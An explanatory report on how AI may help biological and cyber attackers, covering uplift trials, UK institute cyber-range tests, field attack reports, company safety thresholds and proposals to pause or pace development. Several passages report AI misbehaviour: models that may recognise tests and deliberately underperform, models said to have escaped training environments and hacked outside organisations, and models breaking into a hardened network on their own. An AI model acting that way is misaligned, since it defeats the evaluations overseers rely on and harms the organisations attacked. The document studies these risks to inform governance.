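# International Management of AI-Enabled Biological and Cyber Threats, and Proposals for Coordinated Pauses

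## Dual-use AI and the different kinds of pause

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. People use them to write software, suggest diagnoses and plan experiments. The same abilities could help someone break into a hospital's computers or start a disease outbreak. Companies and governments try to limit that danger by testing models before release, restricting who can use the most capable ones, and strengthening defences outside AI, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and eventually the largest AI companies have also proposed that developers slow down or stop together for a time. The word "pause" is used for several such measures, which guard against different dangers.

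*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, defines frontier AI by capability. It sets no fixed size or amount of computation because the boundary shifts as the technology improves. A limit on computation is easy to apply but goes out of date. Rules that limit dangerous abilities last longer, but someone has to test for those abilities.

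### How a model comes into use

Developers build and run a model in six stages that often overlap, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026), to which over 100 experts contributed.

Developers begin by collecting and cleaning text, images and other material, much of it from the internet. At this stage they can remove material that would teach a model dangerous skills. During pre-training, which comes next, the model processes billions or trillions of examples while the training software adjusts its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Engineers measure the work in compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model, which they count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developing a leading system from scratch costs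 hundreds of millions of dollars. Few organisations can afford that, so pre-training is a natural place for a government or a treaty to set a limit.

In post-training, developers refine the model with narrower examples and rewards for good answers. Between rounds of refinement they test it, including for dangerous abilities. A company can compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer or government must act. The required action varies. In the policies that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* surveyed, Meta committed not to release a model in its "high" risk tier and to stop developing one in its "critical" tier. OpenAI committed to halt further development at its own top tier until its protections met a set standard. Much of the confusion about pauses comes from treating a commitment to withhold a finished model as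 the same as a commitment to stop building one.

Developers then combine the model with other software, such as a chat window, web access and content filters, to make a product. Content filters are one kind of safeguard, which is any measure that makes a model harder to misuse. Other safeguards include refusals, account checks and protection of the model's files.

A company can deploy a model internally, for its own staff, or externally. External access ranges from letting customers use only an app, to letting them send the model requests from their own programs or retrain it, to letting anyone download the weights. A developer worried about misuse can choose restricted release, giving the model only to vetted users, temporarily or permanently, or can widen access in steps and look for problems at each one. Anthropic considered its model Claude Mythos too powerful and dangerous for the public,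 according to a CBS News clip in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*.

The last stage is monitoring and updating. The developer of a closed model can watch for abuse, fix faults, close accounts or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's learned parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter it, and nobody can recall it. The developer can therefore hold back an open-weight model only before publication.

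### Dual use and uplift

A dual-use technology can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. An AI model that summarises research on an infection can help a team design a vaccine, but understanding the same research could also help someone who wanted to spread the infection. A model that finds a flaw in a program helps the program's maintainers repair it, and would equally help an intruder who found the flaw first. Developers therefore cannot simply remove the dangerous ability and keep the useful one, because the two are largely the same.

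Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from an AI model, compared with the tools they would otherwise have. If a trainee nurse identifies rashes correctly more often with a model than with a textbook and a search engine, the difference is uplift. Uplift also includes the time a volunteer saves by using a model to repair a security flaw in an afternoon instead of a week.

Writers on AI do not use the word "uplift" consistently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts the research institute RAND, which counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, with the UK's AI Safety Institute, which framed uplift studies around help to people who intend harm. OpenAI rarely used the term, and when it did, it meant the improvement of one model over an earlier one, with no human in the comparison.

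The choice of comparison can determine how much an AI model appears to help people. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared people who had AI models with people who had only the internet. But the tools people would otherwise have may now include last year's AI, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that many capability thresholds don't specify whether the comparison group already has AI help. If the baseline is updated with every release, each new model can appear to add little risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of increases in "marginal risk" (the risk a release adds to what already exists), each acceptable alone, can add up to a large increase.

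### Four kinds of restraint

A deployment pause is a temporary halt to releasing a model or offering it to users. It addresses misuse by outsiders, since people who cannot access a model get no uplift from it. But the company's staff can still run the model and use it to write code for its successor. This limitation has grown as AI has taken on more of the research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) attributed a drastic acceleration since the summer of 2026 mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. A deployment pause also leaves the weights on the company's computers, where someone might steal them.

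Withholding a model from customers does not prevent accidents that start in the developer's own training or testing. In an August 2026 statement, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, US Congressman Josh Gottheimer said that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had recently escaped their training environments and hacked outside organisations (Gottheimer, 2026).

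A scaling pause is a temporary halt to training more capable models. It addresses the risks of future models, which could give attackers more help than current ones do, or which people could lose control of. Existing models stay in use, so the pause does not prevent their misuse, but it gives defenders time to catch up. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California non-profit, drafted an international agreement of this type. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training, and people would keep access to current, safe applications.

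Scale is only one source of AI progress. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from giving models more compute while they work on a problem. A halt that covered only the largest training runs would still allow both, so the draft by Scher and colleagues also restricts dangerous research.

Pacing means deliberately slowing the improvement of frontier models without stopping it. It addresses the danger that their abilities grow faster than the safeguards, tests and laws meant to contain them. Amodei, who favours pacing, says that it "does not mean halting model training" and that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and to let outsiders confirm it. Amodei proposes that this confirmation come from embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a developer. Pacing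 sacrifices less than a halt but is harder to define, because an observer can tell whether a company has stopped training, but judging whether progress is "too fast" requires an agreed measure of progress and an agreed limit.

A permanent ban has no end date and no condition for lifting it. It would suit a technology that no safeguard could make acceptable, but it would give up every benefit the technology might have brought. The best-known proposals for a halt are conditional, though critics sometimes treat calls for a halt as calls for a permanent ban. The Statement on Superintelligence, a 2025 petition against building AI that surpasses human intelligence, called for a prohibition "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, in the wording reproduced by Turning Point USA, a conservative campaign group. The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues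 would last until development can proceed without the dangers they describe. If nobody can say what evidence would satisfy such conditions, a conditional halt may last as long as a permanent one.

*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that a developer pause "certain research and development activities" if its model fails a test for dangerous abilities, and that other developers pause related work. This could mean a deployment pause, a scaling pause or both, depending on which activities the parties chose.

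### Who would take part, and why borders matter

The leading developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, train frontier models and are the first to decide whether to release them. Makers of open-weight models, such as the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI, publish models that others can run and modify without asking permission. Government testing institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, examine models for dangerous abilities. Chip suppliers such as Nvidia sell the hardware needed to train frontier models, so they could help to enforce a limit on compute. States set up treaty bodies to run agreements and, in some cases, to inspect one another.

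Any joint action by these parties depends on verification, which means checking that each party is keeping the agreement. Without it, each has reason to fear that another will defect, breaking a joint commitment to gain an advantage over those who keep it.

A rule in one country addresses only part of the problem, because people can use a model over the internet from almost anywhere, and computer viruses and diseases spread across borders. With a closed model, one company still controls access, and a government with authority over that company can have the model corrected or withdrawn for users everywhere. No company has that control over an open-weight model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call publication "one-directional" in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are public.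 They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, so the description comes partly from a company that publishes weights itself.

Websites that host models can take down a dangerous one, which deters casual users, but copies survive on private computers and elsewhere online. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that users have retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that the chain of changes behind a model often crosses several jurisdictions. A government that wanted to undo a release would have no single company to instruct, and many of the people holding copies would live outside its territory.

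Some open-weight releases are still reasonable. They let hospitals keep patient data on their own machines, and security teams can adapt a model to their own networks without depending on a foreign supplier. Tse and colleagues also note that the largest open-weight models take substantial compute and expertise to run and retrain, so for now the risk of misuse at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors. They conclude that developers should set lower thresholds for caution with open-weight models than with closed ones, because they cannot correct a mistake after release.

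Countries differ widely in their readiness for AI problems that originate abroad. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. Most had institutions in place, but fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Cross-border exchange of risk information was among the clearest gaps.

### Timeline

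- March 2023: An open letter calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.
- November 2023: Governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England commission the *International AI Safety Report* series.
- October 2025: The Statement on Superintelligence appears.
- November 2025: Scher and colleagues publish their draft agreement.
- 28 July 2026: Staff of the leading AI companies publish *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support the development of tools for slowing automated AI research. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports the number of signatories the next day.
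- 12 September 2026: The four biggest AI companies endorse a slower pace of development, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.
- September 2026: The US and Chinese presidents agree to open a channel on AI safety, as reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).
- 19 November 2026: The two presidents meet in Shenzhen, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Donald Trump rejects global regulation of AI while Xi Jinping calls for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

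## Measuring how much AI helps biological and cyber attackers

Any decision to restrict or pause a model depends on an estimate of how much it would help someone do harm. Researchers cannot measure this directly, because they cannot ask volunteers to attempt a real attack. Instead, they use five kinds of partial evidence, ranging from written questions, which are cheap but far removed from a real attack, to records of attacks that have already happened.

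### Five kinds of evidence

The weakest method is the question test, in which testers give a model a fixed set of problems and mark its answers. It is quick to run, and testers can compare the score with those of earlier models. A high score shows that the model can produce expert answers, but a beginner might not know what to ask, or might fail to put a correct answer into practice. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, point out that existing biology tests cover facts and short on-screen tasks but not the hands-on skill that laboratory work requires.

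In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model. They can follow up on promising answers and judge whether they would work in practice. But the results depend a lot on which specialists take part, and an expert's success is a poor guide to what a beginner could do. Red-teaming also usually has no comparison group working without the model, so it cannot measure uplift.

A controlled trial can measure how much AI helps people with a task. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI and give both groups the same task. Random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike, so a difference in success beyond what chance would explain is uplift in the strict sense. Trials are slow and expensive, and the participants are volunteers working on a safe substitute for the dangerous task.

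Tests can be more realistic for cyberattacks, because real attacks also take place on computers. Testers build a simulated network, called a cyber range, and have a model try to break into it. This shows whether the model can complete an attack from beginning to end, including recovering from its own mistakes. Usually no person works alongside the model, so the result measures what the model can do alone, not how much it would help a human attacker.

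Records of real misuse are the strongest evidence that harm is happening, but they are a weak measure of how much AI helps attackers. Investigators see only the attacks that somebody noticed and reported, often cannot tell whether the attacker used AI, and never see what the same attacker would have achieved without it.

### How to read an uplift figure

Suppose that 5% of people succeed at a task using the internet alone and 10% succeed using the internet and an AI model. The uplift is 5 percentage points as a difference, or 2 as a ratio. The difference gives the number of extra successes, five for every hundred people who try. The ratio is the proportional change in a person's chance of success, and it can sound alarming when that chance is tiny, because a rise from one in a million to two in a million is also a doubling. A rise from 50% to 55% is again 5 points, but the ratio is only 1.1.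 Estimating harm requires the difference, the number of people who would try, and the damage each success would do.

Some studies report an odds ratio, which is easy to mistake for a ratio of success rates. Odds are successes divided by failures, so a 5% success rate gives odds of 1/19 and a 10% success rate gives odds of 1/9. The odds ratio is then about 2.1, while the ratio of success rates is 2. The two ratios are close when success is rare and differ more as it becomes common.

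A small trial can easily miss a doubling of the success rate. If AI raises the true rate from 5% to 10%, a trial with 100 people in each group might see 5 succeed without AI and 10 succeed with it. But if AI made no difference and the same 15 people would have succeeded in either group, dividing the 200 at random would still put ten or more of the 15 in one group or the other over a quarter of the time. By the usual statistical standards, the researchers would therefore have to report no significant difference. They would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this doubling. "No significant difference" in a small trial means that the researchers could not tell whether the model helped, but readers often take it to mean that the model gave no help.

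### Trials with biology novices

Hands-on laboratory studies of AI assistance are rare, and according to Hong and colleagues, earlier studies had ten or fewer participants or covered only short tasks. Their trial, run by the research organisation Active Site in the summer of 2025, had 153 participants with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks they came to a fully equipped laboratory for four-hour sessions, 39 in all, and worked alone on five tasks that together model a piece of dual-use biology. They received safety training but no instructions for the tasks, and had to work out which materials they needed.

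The comparison group of 76 could use ordinary websites and videos. The other 77 could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block some dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using such models before the random assignment. The researchers registered in advance that their main measure would be how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

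With nine successes in total, the trial had little power to detect an effect on that measure. The statistical range runs from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6, so it includes the doubling in the worked example. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a model they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is more informative than the headline comparison but less trustworthy than a measure fixed beforehand. The upper end of its range may be the most useful part, because it makes a very large effect from the models of mid-2025 unlikely.

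Other measures suggest a modest benefit from AI. On one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a gap just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also completed that task about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher success rate than the internet group on 21 of them.

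Simple arithmetic shows one way people can get further at nearly every step and still finish no more often. If a job has ten steps and a beginner has a 75% chance of passing each, about 5.6% of beginners will finish. Help that raises the chance at a single step to 95% brings the total only to about 7%, while help that raises every step to 80% nearly doubles it, to 10.7%. A model that gets beginners started quickly but cannot get them past the hardest steps will therefore have little effect on final success, but one that becomes slightly better at everything could have a large effect. For this reason, the 2025 result may not hold for later models.

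A separate study by Zhang tested only biology tasks that people do on a computer and found a large effect. AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and their accuracy was about three and a half times as high. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions, the average score was 0.277 with AI and 0.051 with the internet alone. The scores were 0.413 and 0.104 on a test about human pathogens, and 0.778 and 0.167 on one coding task. Novices with AI often performed close to or above the level of human experts.

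| Study | Comparison | Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 77 novices with AI and internet, 76 with internet only | Completed three core laboratory tasks in eight weeks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Hong and colleagues | The same groups | Completed one of those core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Zhang | Novices with AI, novices with internet only | Accuracy on computer-based biology tasks | Over 17% | About 5% |

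The two studies measured different things, so their results are compatible. A novice can complete a computer-based task by passing on a model's correct answer, but in a laboratory they must also handle equipment, notice when something looks wrong, and repeat the work until it comes out right. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people pick up by watching and practising and find hard to put into words. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, although 60% of the AI group had uploaded images for the models to analyse. Over the weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

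Wrong answers also do more harm in a laboratory. On the task that depended most on exact specifications, the models frequently gave incorrect ones. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups asked for the right materials about equally often. A beginner can't easily catch such an error until the experiment fails, perhaps days later.

Some of the laboratory barrier may fall as models improve, because better models correct errors in specifications. The same reasoning does not apply to manual skill. A model that watched live video of someone's work and commented on it might teach some of that skill, but a 2025 trial in which people typed questions cannot measure how much.

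### Simulated attacks on computer networks

Evaluators have struggled to write cyber tests that stay difficult. The UK's AI Security Institute began with tasks that each covered a single skill. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models could complete half of the apprentice-level tasks by late 2025, up from just over 10% in early 2024. By the spring of 2026, the strongest models were passing most of the expert-level tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives average pass rates of 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with the older GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 at around 50%.

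The institute also tracks the length of tasks that models can complete on their own. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well beyond both trends, and the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether they mark the start of a faster trend. This is uncertain partly because the newest models had begun to exceed what the test suite could measure, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports. Once models solve nearly everything in a test, their scores show only a minimum for their ability, and two models of very different strength can get the same score.

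Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks, were meant to stay difficult for models longer than other tests. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network with a way in deliberately left open. The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which follows many standard defensive practices and has no deliberate way in. On 1 December 2026 the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both OpenAI models had broken in on every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time.

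*Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, with a twelfth cut short by an unrelated fault. Twelve successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate of about 78%, but hardly with a much lower one. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for its predecessor. Cost affects how many people could afford to repeat an attack, and how often.

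People spent five months building the range, and the model's fastest run took five hours. Some press coverage compared the two figures, but as Thesis9 points out, building a test and passing it are different jobs, so the comparison does not show how AI attackers compare with human ones. The institute put more emphasis on how the models worked. Given only a goal, they formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its earlier ranges.

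Several features of the test made success easier than it would be against a well-run company. Automated protection was running, but no security team was watching or responding. An error in the set-up gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended, so the runs resemble an attack by someone who already has some access to the network. One protective feature of the operating system was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the most recent security updates. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, although Thesis9 notes that a smaller network also offers fewer ways in.

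The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do but not what a member of the public could get them to do. It is consistent with OpenAI's decision to place GPT-6.2 in its top tier of cyber risk. The test may understate the danger, and the institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". Zorz notes that the institute did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, and that a person steering the model, or a larger budget, could improve on these results.

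Results from Irregular, a private evaluator, are less uniform. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra on challenges involving real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on the easy tier, from 15% to 30% on the medium tier and from 17% to 39% on the hard tier. Neither model solved a challenge in the top tier, which Irregular calls Elite. Both models did better on the hard tier than on the medium one, so human difficulty ratings are an unreliable guide to how well a model will do. A model might therefore cross a capability threshold set at "can solve hard tasks" before it could reliably solve medium ones.

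The US counterpart of the UK institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In the summer of 2026 it published tests of Chinese open-weight models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that the model, released in June, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, and that its cyber ability was about level with that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In July the two institutes together examined the cyber capabilities of another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

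The UK AI Security Institute found a similar delay: the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to an Anthropic model released five months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The institute cautions that this does not predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps in ability. If they do, anyone might be able to download a model with a dangerous ability less than half a year after a restricted model first shows it.

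### AI-assisted attacks in the field

Attackers are already using AI, mostly to carry out familiar kinds of attack faster. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers who combine automated tools, many of them designed for legitimate security testing, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The NCSC observed that the weaknesses they exploit are not new and that the tools give a typical attacker nothing that was previously out of reach. It still called the result an uplift in capability, because the tools search more thoroughly than people do, work faster and cost little to run at scale.

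This uplift saves attackers time and money, so a test that measures only whether a person could do something with AI that they could not do without it would miss it. This kind of uplift also means that familiar defences still work. The NCSC judged that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, and that the current tools are "noisy", which makes them easy to detect, though that could change if someone designs quieter ones.

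Three weeks earlier the agency had been more tentative. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that software suppliers were finding and fixing far more flaws than before, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerned newly found software flaws, while the later one concerned attacks on old weaknesses such as forgotten keys. Together they suggest that attackers in the autumn of 2026 had little need for the kind of original research that the Astra models carried out in the Zero Energy tests, because old weaknesses still gave them enough ways in. Limited access to the strongest models may also help explain why exploitation had not kept pace, but the published evidence does not separate the two explanations.

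Companies in Japan must report leaks of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within days of discovering them. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) gives fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access a month from April to June, and 830 in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for September, so the daily average rose about fivefold, from 10 in September to 52 in early October. There were 1,256 reports in the whole of the previous fiscal year.

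The figures are good evidence that breaches became much more common, but weak evidence of how much AI contributed. Nippon.com writes only that AI is "thought" to have helped with many of the breaches. One attack on a cloud provider can lead many of its customers to file separate reports, so 830 reports may reflect far fewer attacks. Breaches are also reported after they are discovered, which can be long after the break-in. However, Xinhua notes that the count leaves out financial and telecommunications firms, so it may miss other breaches.

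The American evidence has the opposite weakness, in that it clearly identifies the use of AI but gives no numbers. On 5 December 2026, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including governments and law enforcement. ("Super intelligence" is the US administration's official term for AI, regardless of how capable the models are.) *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) points out that the FBI named no victims and announced no arrests. In the same week, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

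The British, Japanese and American agencies have different sources of information, but their reports all date the increase to the same few months, which makes a real rise in AI-assisted attacks very likely. None of the agencies has a comparison group, so they can't tell how many of the attacks would have happened without AI.

### When a model may recognise a test

All of the laboratory evidence depends on models performing in tests as they would in ordinary use, an assumption that has become less safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models now distinguish test settings from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. A model's output sometimes includes remarks that a task looks like an evaluation. Such a remark does not prove that the model changed its behavior as a result, but testers can no longer rule that out.

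A model's ability to recognize tests weakens reassuring results about what it can do, but not alarming ones. If a model breaks into a network during a test, it is able to break into that network, whether or not it recognized the test. A failure, however, might mean either that the model lacks the ability or that it has the ability but did not use it.

A test that finds no dangerous ability is less reassuring if the model may have recognised the test and underperformed. As a hypothetical example, suppose testers think a model is equally likely to have or lack a dangerous ability, and their test detects the ability 95% of the time when the model performs fully. If the test doesn't detect the ability, the chance that the model has it falls from 50% to about 5%. But if a model with the ability had a 30% chance of recognising the test and underperforming, the same result would lower the chance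 only to about 25%. A company would then have much less reason to release the model with confidence.

Tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, or stays within the limits it was given, have a related problem. Good behaviour in these tests can be falsely reassuring, because a model that recognises the test may behave better than it would with real users. Switching off safeguards, as the UK institute did for Zero Energy, removes ordinary refusals but cannot guarantee that the model will perform as well as it can.

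This problem may affect human trials less, since a volunteer struggling with a real experiment asks the sort of questions any student would ask. It does not affect records of real attacks, so developers can compare what a model did in tests with what it does after release. By then, however, they cannot withdraw an open-weight model.

### Why biology is harder to judge

Cyberattacks happen every day, and most do limited damage. Defenders can count them and correct their estimates within weeks, as the NCSC did during November 2026. Simulated networks use the same kinds of software as real ones, so success in a test carries over fairly well to real targets, allowing for the absence of defenders in the simulation.

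Biological risk is hard to measure because the event people fear most, a deliberate epidemic, would be extremely rare and could be disastrous the first time. Its absence is weak evidence that the risk is low, since three years without one would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an underlying rate as high as one a year. Governments and companies have to judge the danger from proxies, such as scores on question tests and novices' progress on harmless tasks, and there are no frequent small incidents to check those proxies against.

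The proxies also measure only part of the path to harm. A novice who completed every task in the Active Site trial would still be far from able to cause an outbreak, which also requires intent and other skills. But the trial excluded people with laboratory training, who might benefit more from the same models because they can recognise a wrong answer. The results for novices therefore don't set an upper limit on uplift for trained people.

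The delay in laboratory studies makes the problem worse. Active Site's participants finished in August 2025 and Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, and by then the companies had moved on to newer models. A cyber range, by contrast, can test a model before its release and give a result in days. A developer deciding whether to release a model with stronger biological abilities has question scores for that model but laboratory results only for its predecessors, and has to guess how much the laboratory results would change with the scores.

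## Company thresholds, safeguards and restricted release

Most large developers make that decision under a frontier safety framework, a published document listing the dangers a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, compares twelve of these frameworks, none of them from a Chinese company.

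### From a named danger to a public report

To set a threshold, a company first identifies a danger and how a model could contribute to it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then sets a capability threshold at the minimum abilities a model would need to do so.

Google tests a new model before first releasing it outside the company, and tests later versions only if their abilities have grown meaningfully. It also sets an "alert threshold" below the actual threshold, because a model may improve before it is tested again. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance in October 2024 because fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious. Staff must now use all the evidence to argue that a model is safe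 enough, which is more flexible but harder for outsiders to check.

If a model reaches a threshold, the company applies safeguards to protect the weights from theft and to limit what users can get from the model. Anthropic (2026) describes four layers of limits on use, which it planned in 2024. Access controls match the protections to the user. Classifiers, which are separate AI models, scan requests and answers in real time. Slower monitoring then checks the answers more thoroughly, and a response procedure deals with new jailbreaks, which are ways to get around a model's safeguards.

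Senior staff then decide on release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs. After release, the company watches for misuse and may revise its assessment.

The last step is reporting. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and some that only its staff use. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, covers a single model and has sections on biological risk, cyber risk and whether the model might deliberately underperform in tests.

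### How the thresholds differ

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has two tiers, High and Critical. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but none for cyberattacks. Google has one main threshold for each danger, and a lower one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks that would do significant but not severe harm.

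| Threshold | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | The model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | None |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | The model can replace a world-leading specialist whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit | None |
| OpenAI, High | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | The model makes it easier to attack at scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets |
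| OpenAI, Critical | The model helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does the whole job without human help | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
| Google, uplift level 1 | The model gives people with low to medium resources uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | The model gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |

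Because the thresholds use words such as "significantly", "meaningful" and "severe", the company decides where the line falls. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, calls the High threshold for cyberattacks vague and warns that a model could greatly strengthen human attackers before it automated anything. That warning matters because, in November 2026, Britain's NCSC reported faster, cheaper versions of familiar attacks.

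The companies are more precise about the baseline for comparison, and each uses a fixed one that does not shift with every release. Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI, OpenAI measures biological help against the tools of 2021, and Anthropic sets its novel-weapons threshold relative to the best models of 2023.

Companies sometimes hold a model back for reasons other than a threshold. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, yet it kept Claude Mythos from the public and gave selected defenders access to it through Project Glasswing.

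### When safeguards are not ready

OpenAI commits not to deploy a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, which amounts to a deployment pause. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in an upcoming model, one day after reaching that conclusion. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. OpenAI acted on this uncertainty rather than wait for proof that might have come too late.

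If a model reaches a misuse threshold, Google releases it only after an internal body accepts the remaining risk. If that body refuses, staff can still use the model and continue developing it, provided the weights are secure enough. Google's framework therefore provides for a deployment pause for biological and cyber misuse, but not a scaling pause.

Anthropic's position has changed the most. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it originally committed to pause both development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment with two lists, one of what it plans to do regardless of other companies and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. On its own list, it plans to maintain or improve its existing protections against biological weapons. The industry list is stricter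 and requires a strong argument that the model will not make users, or anyone who steals it, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard for non-novel weapons but does not guarantee it, and it says it cannot commit to the industry list unilaterally.

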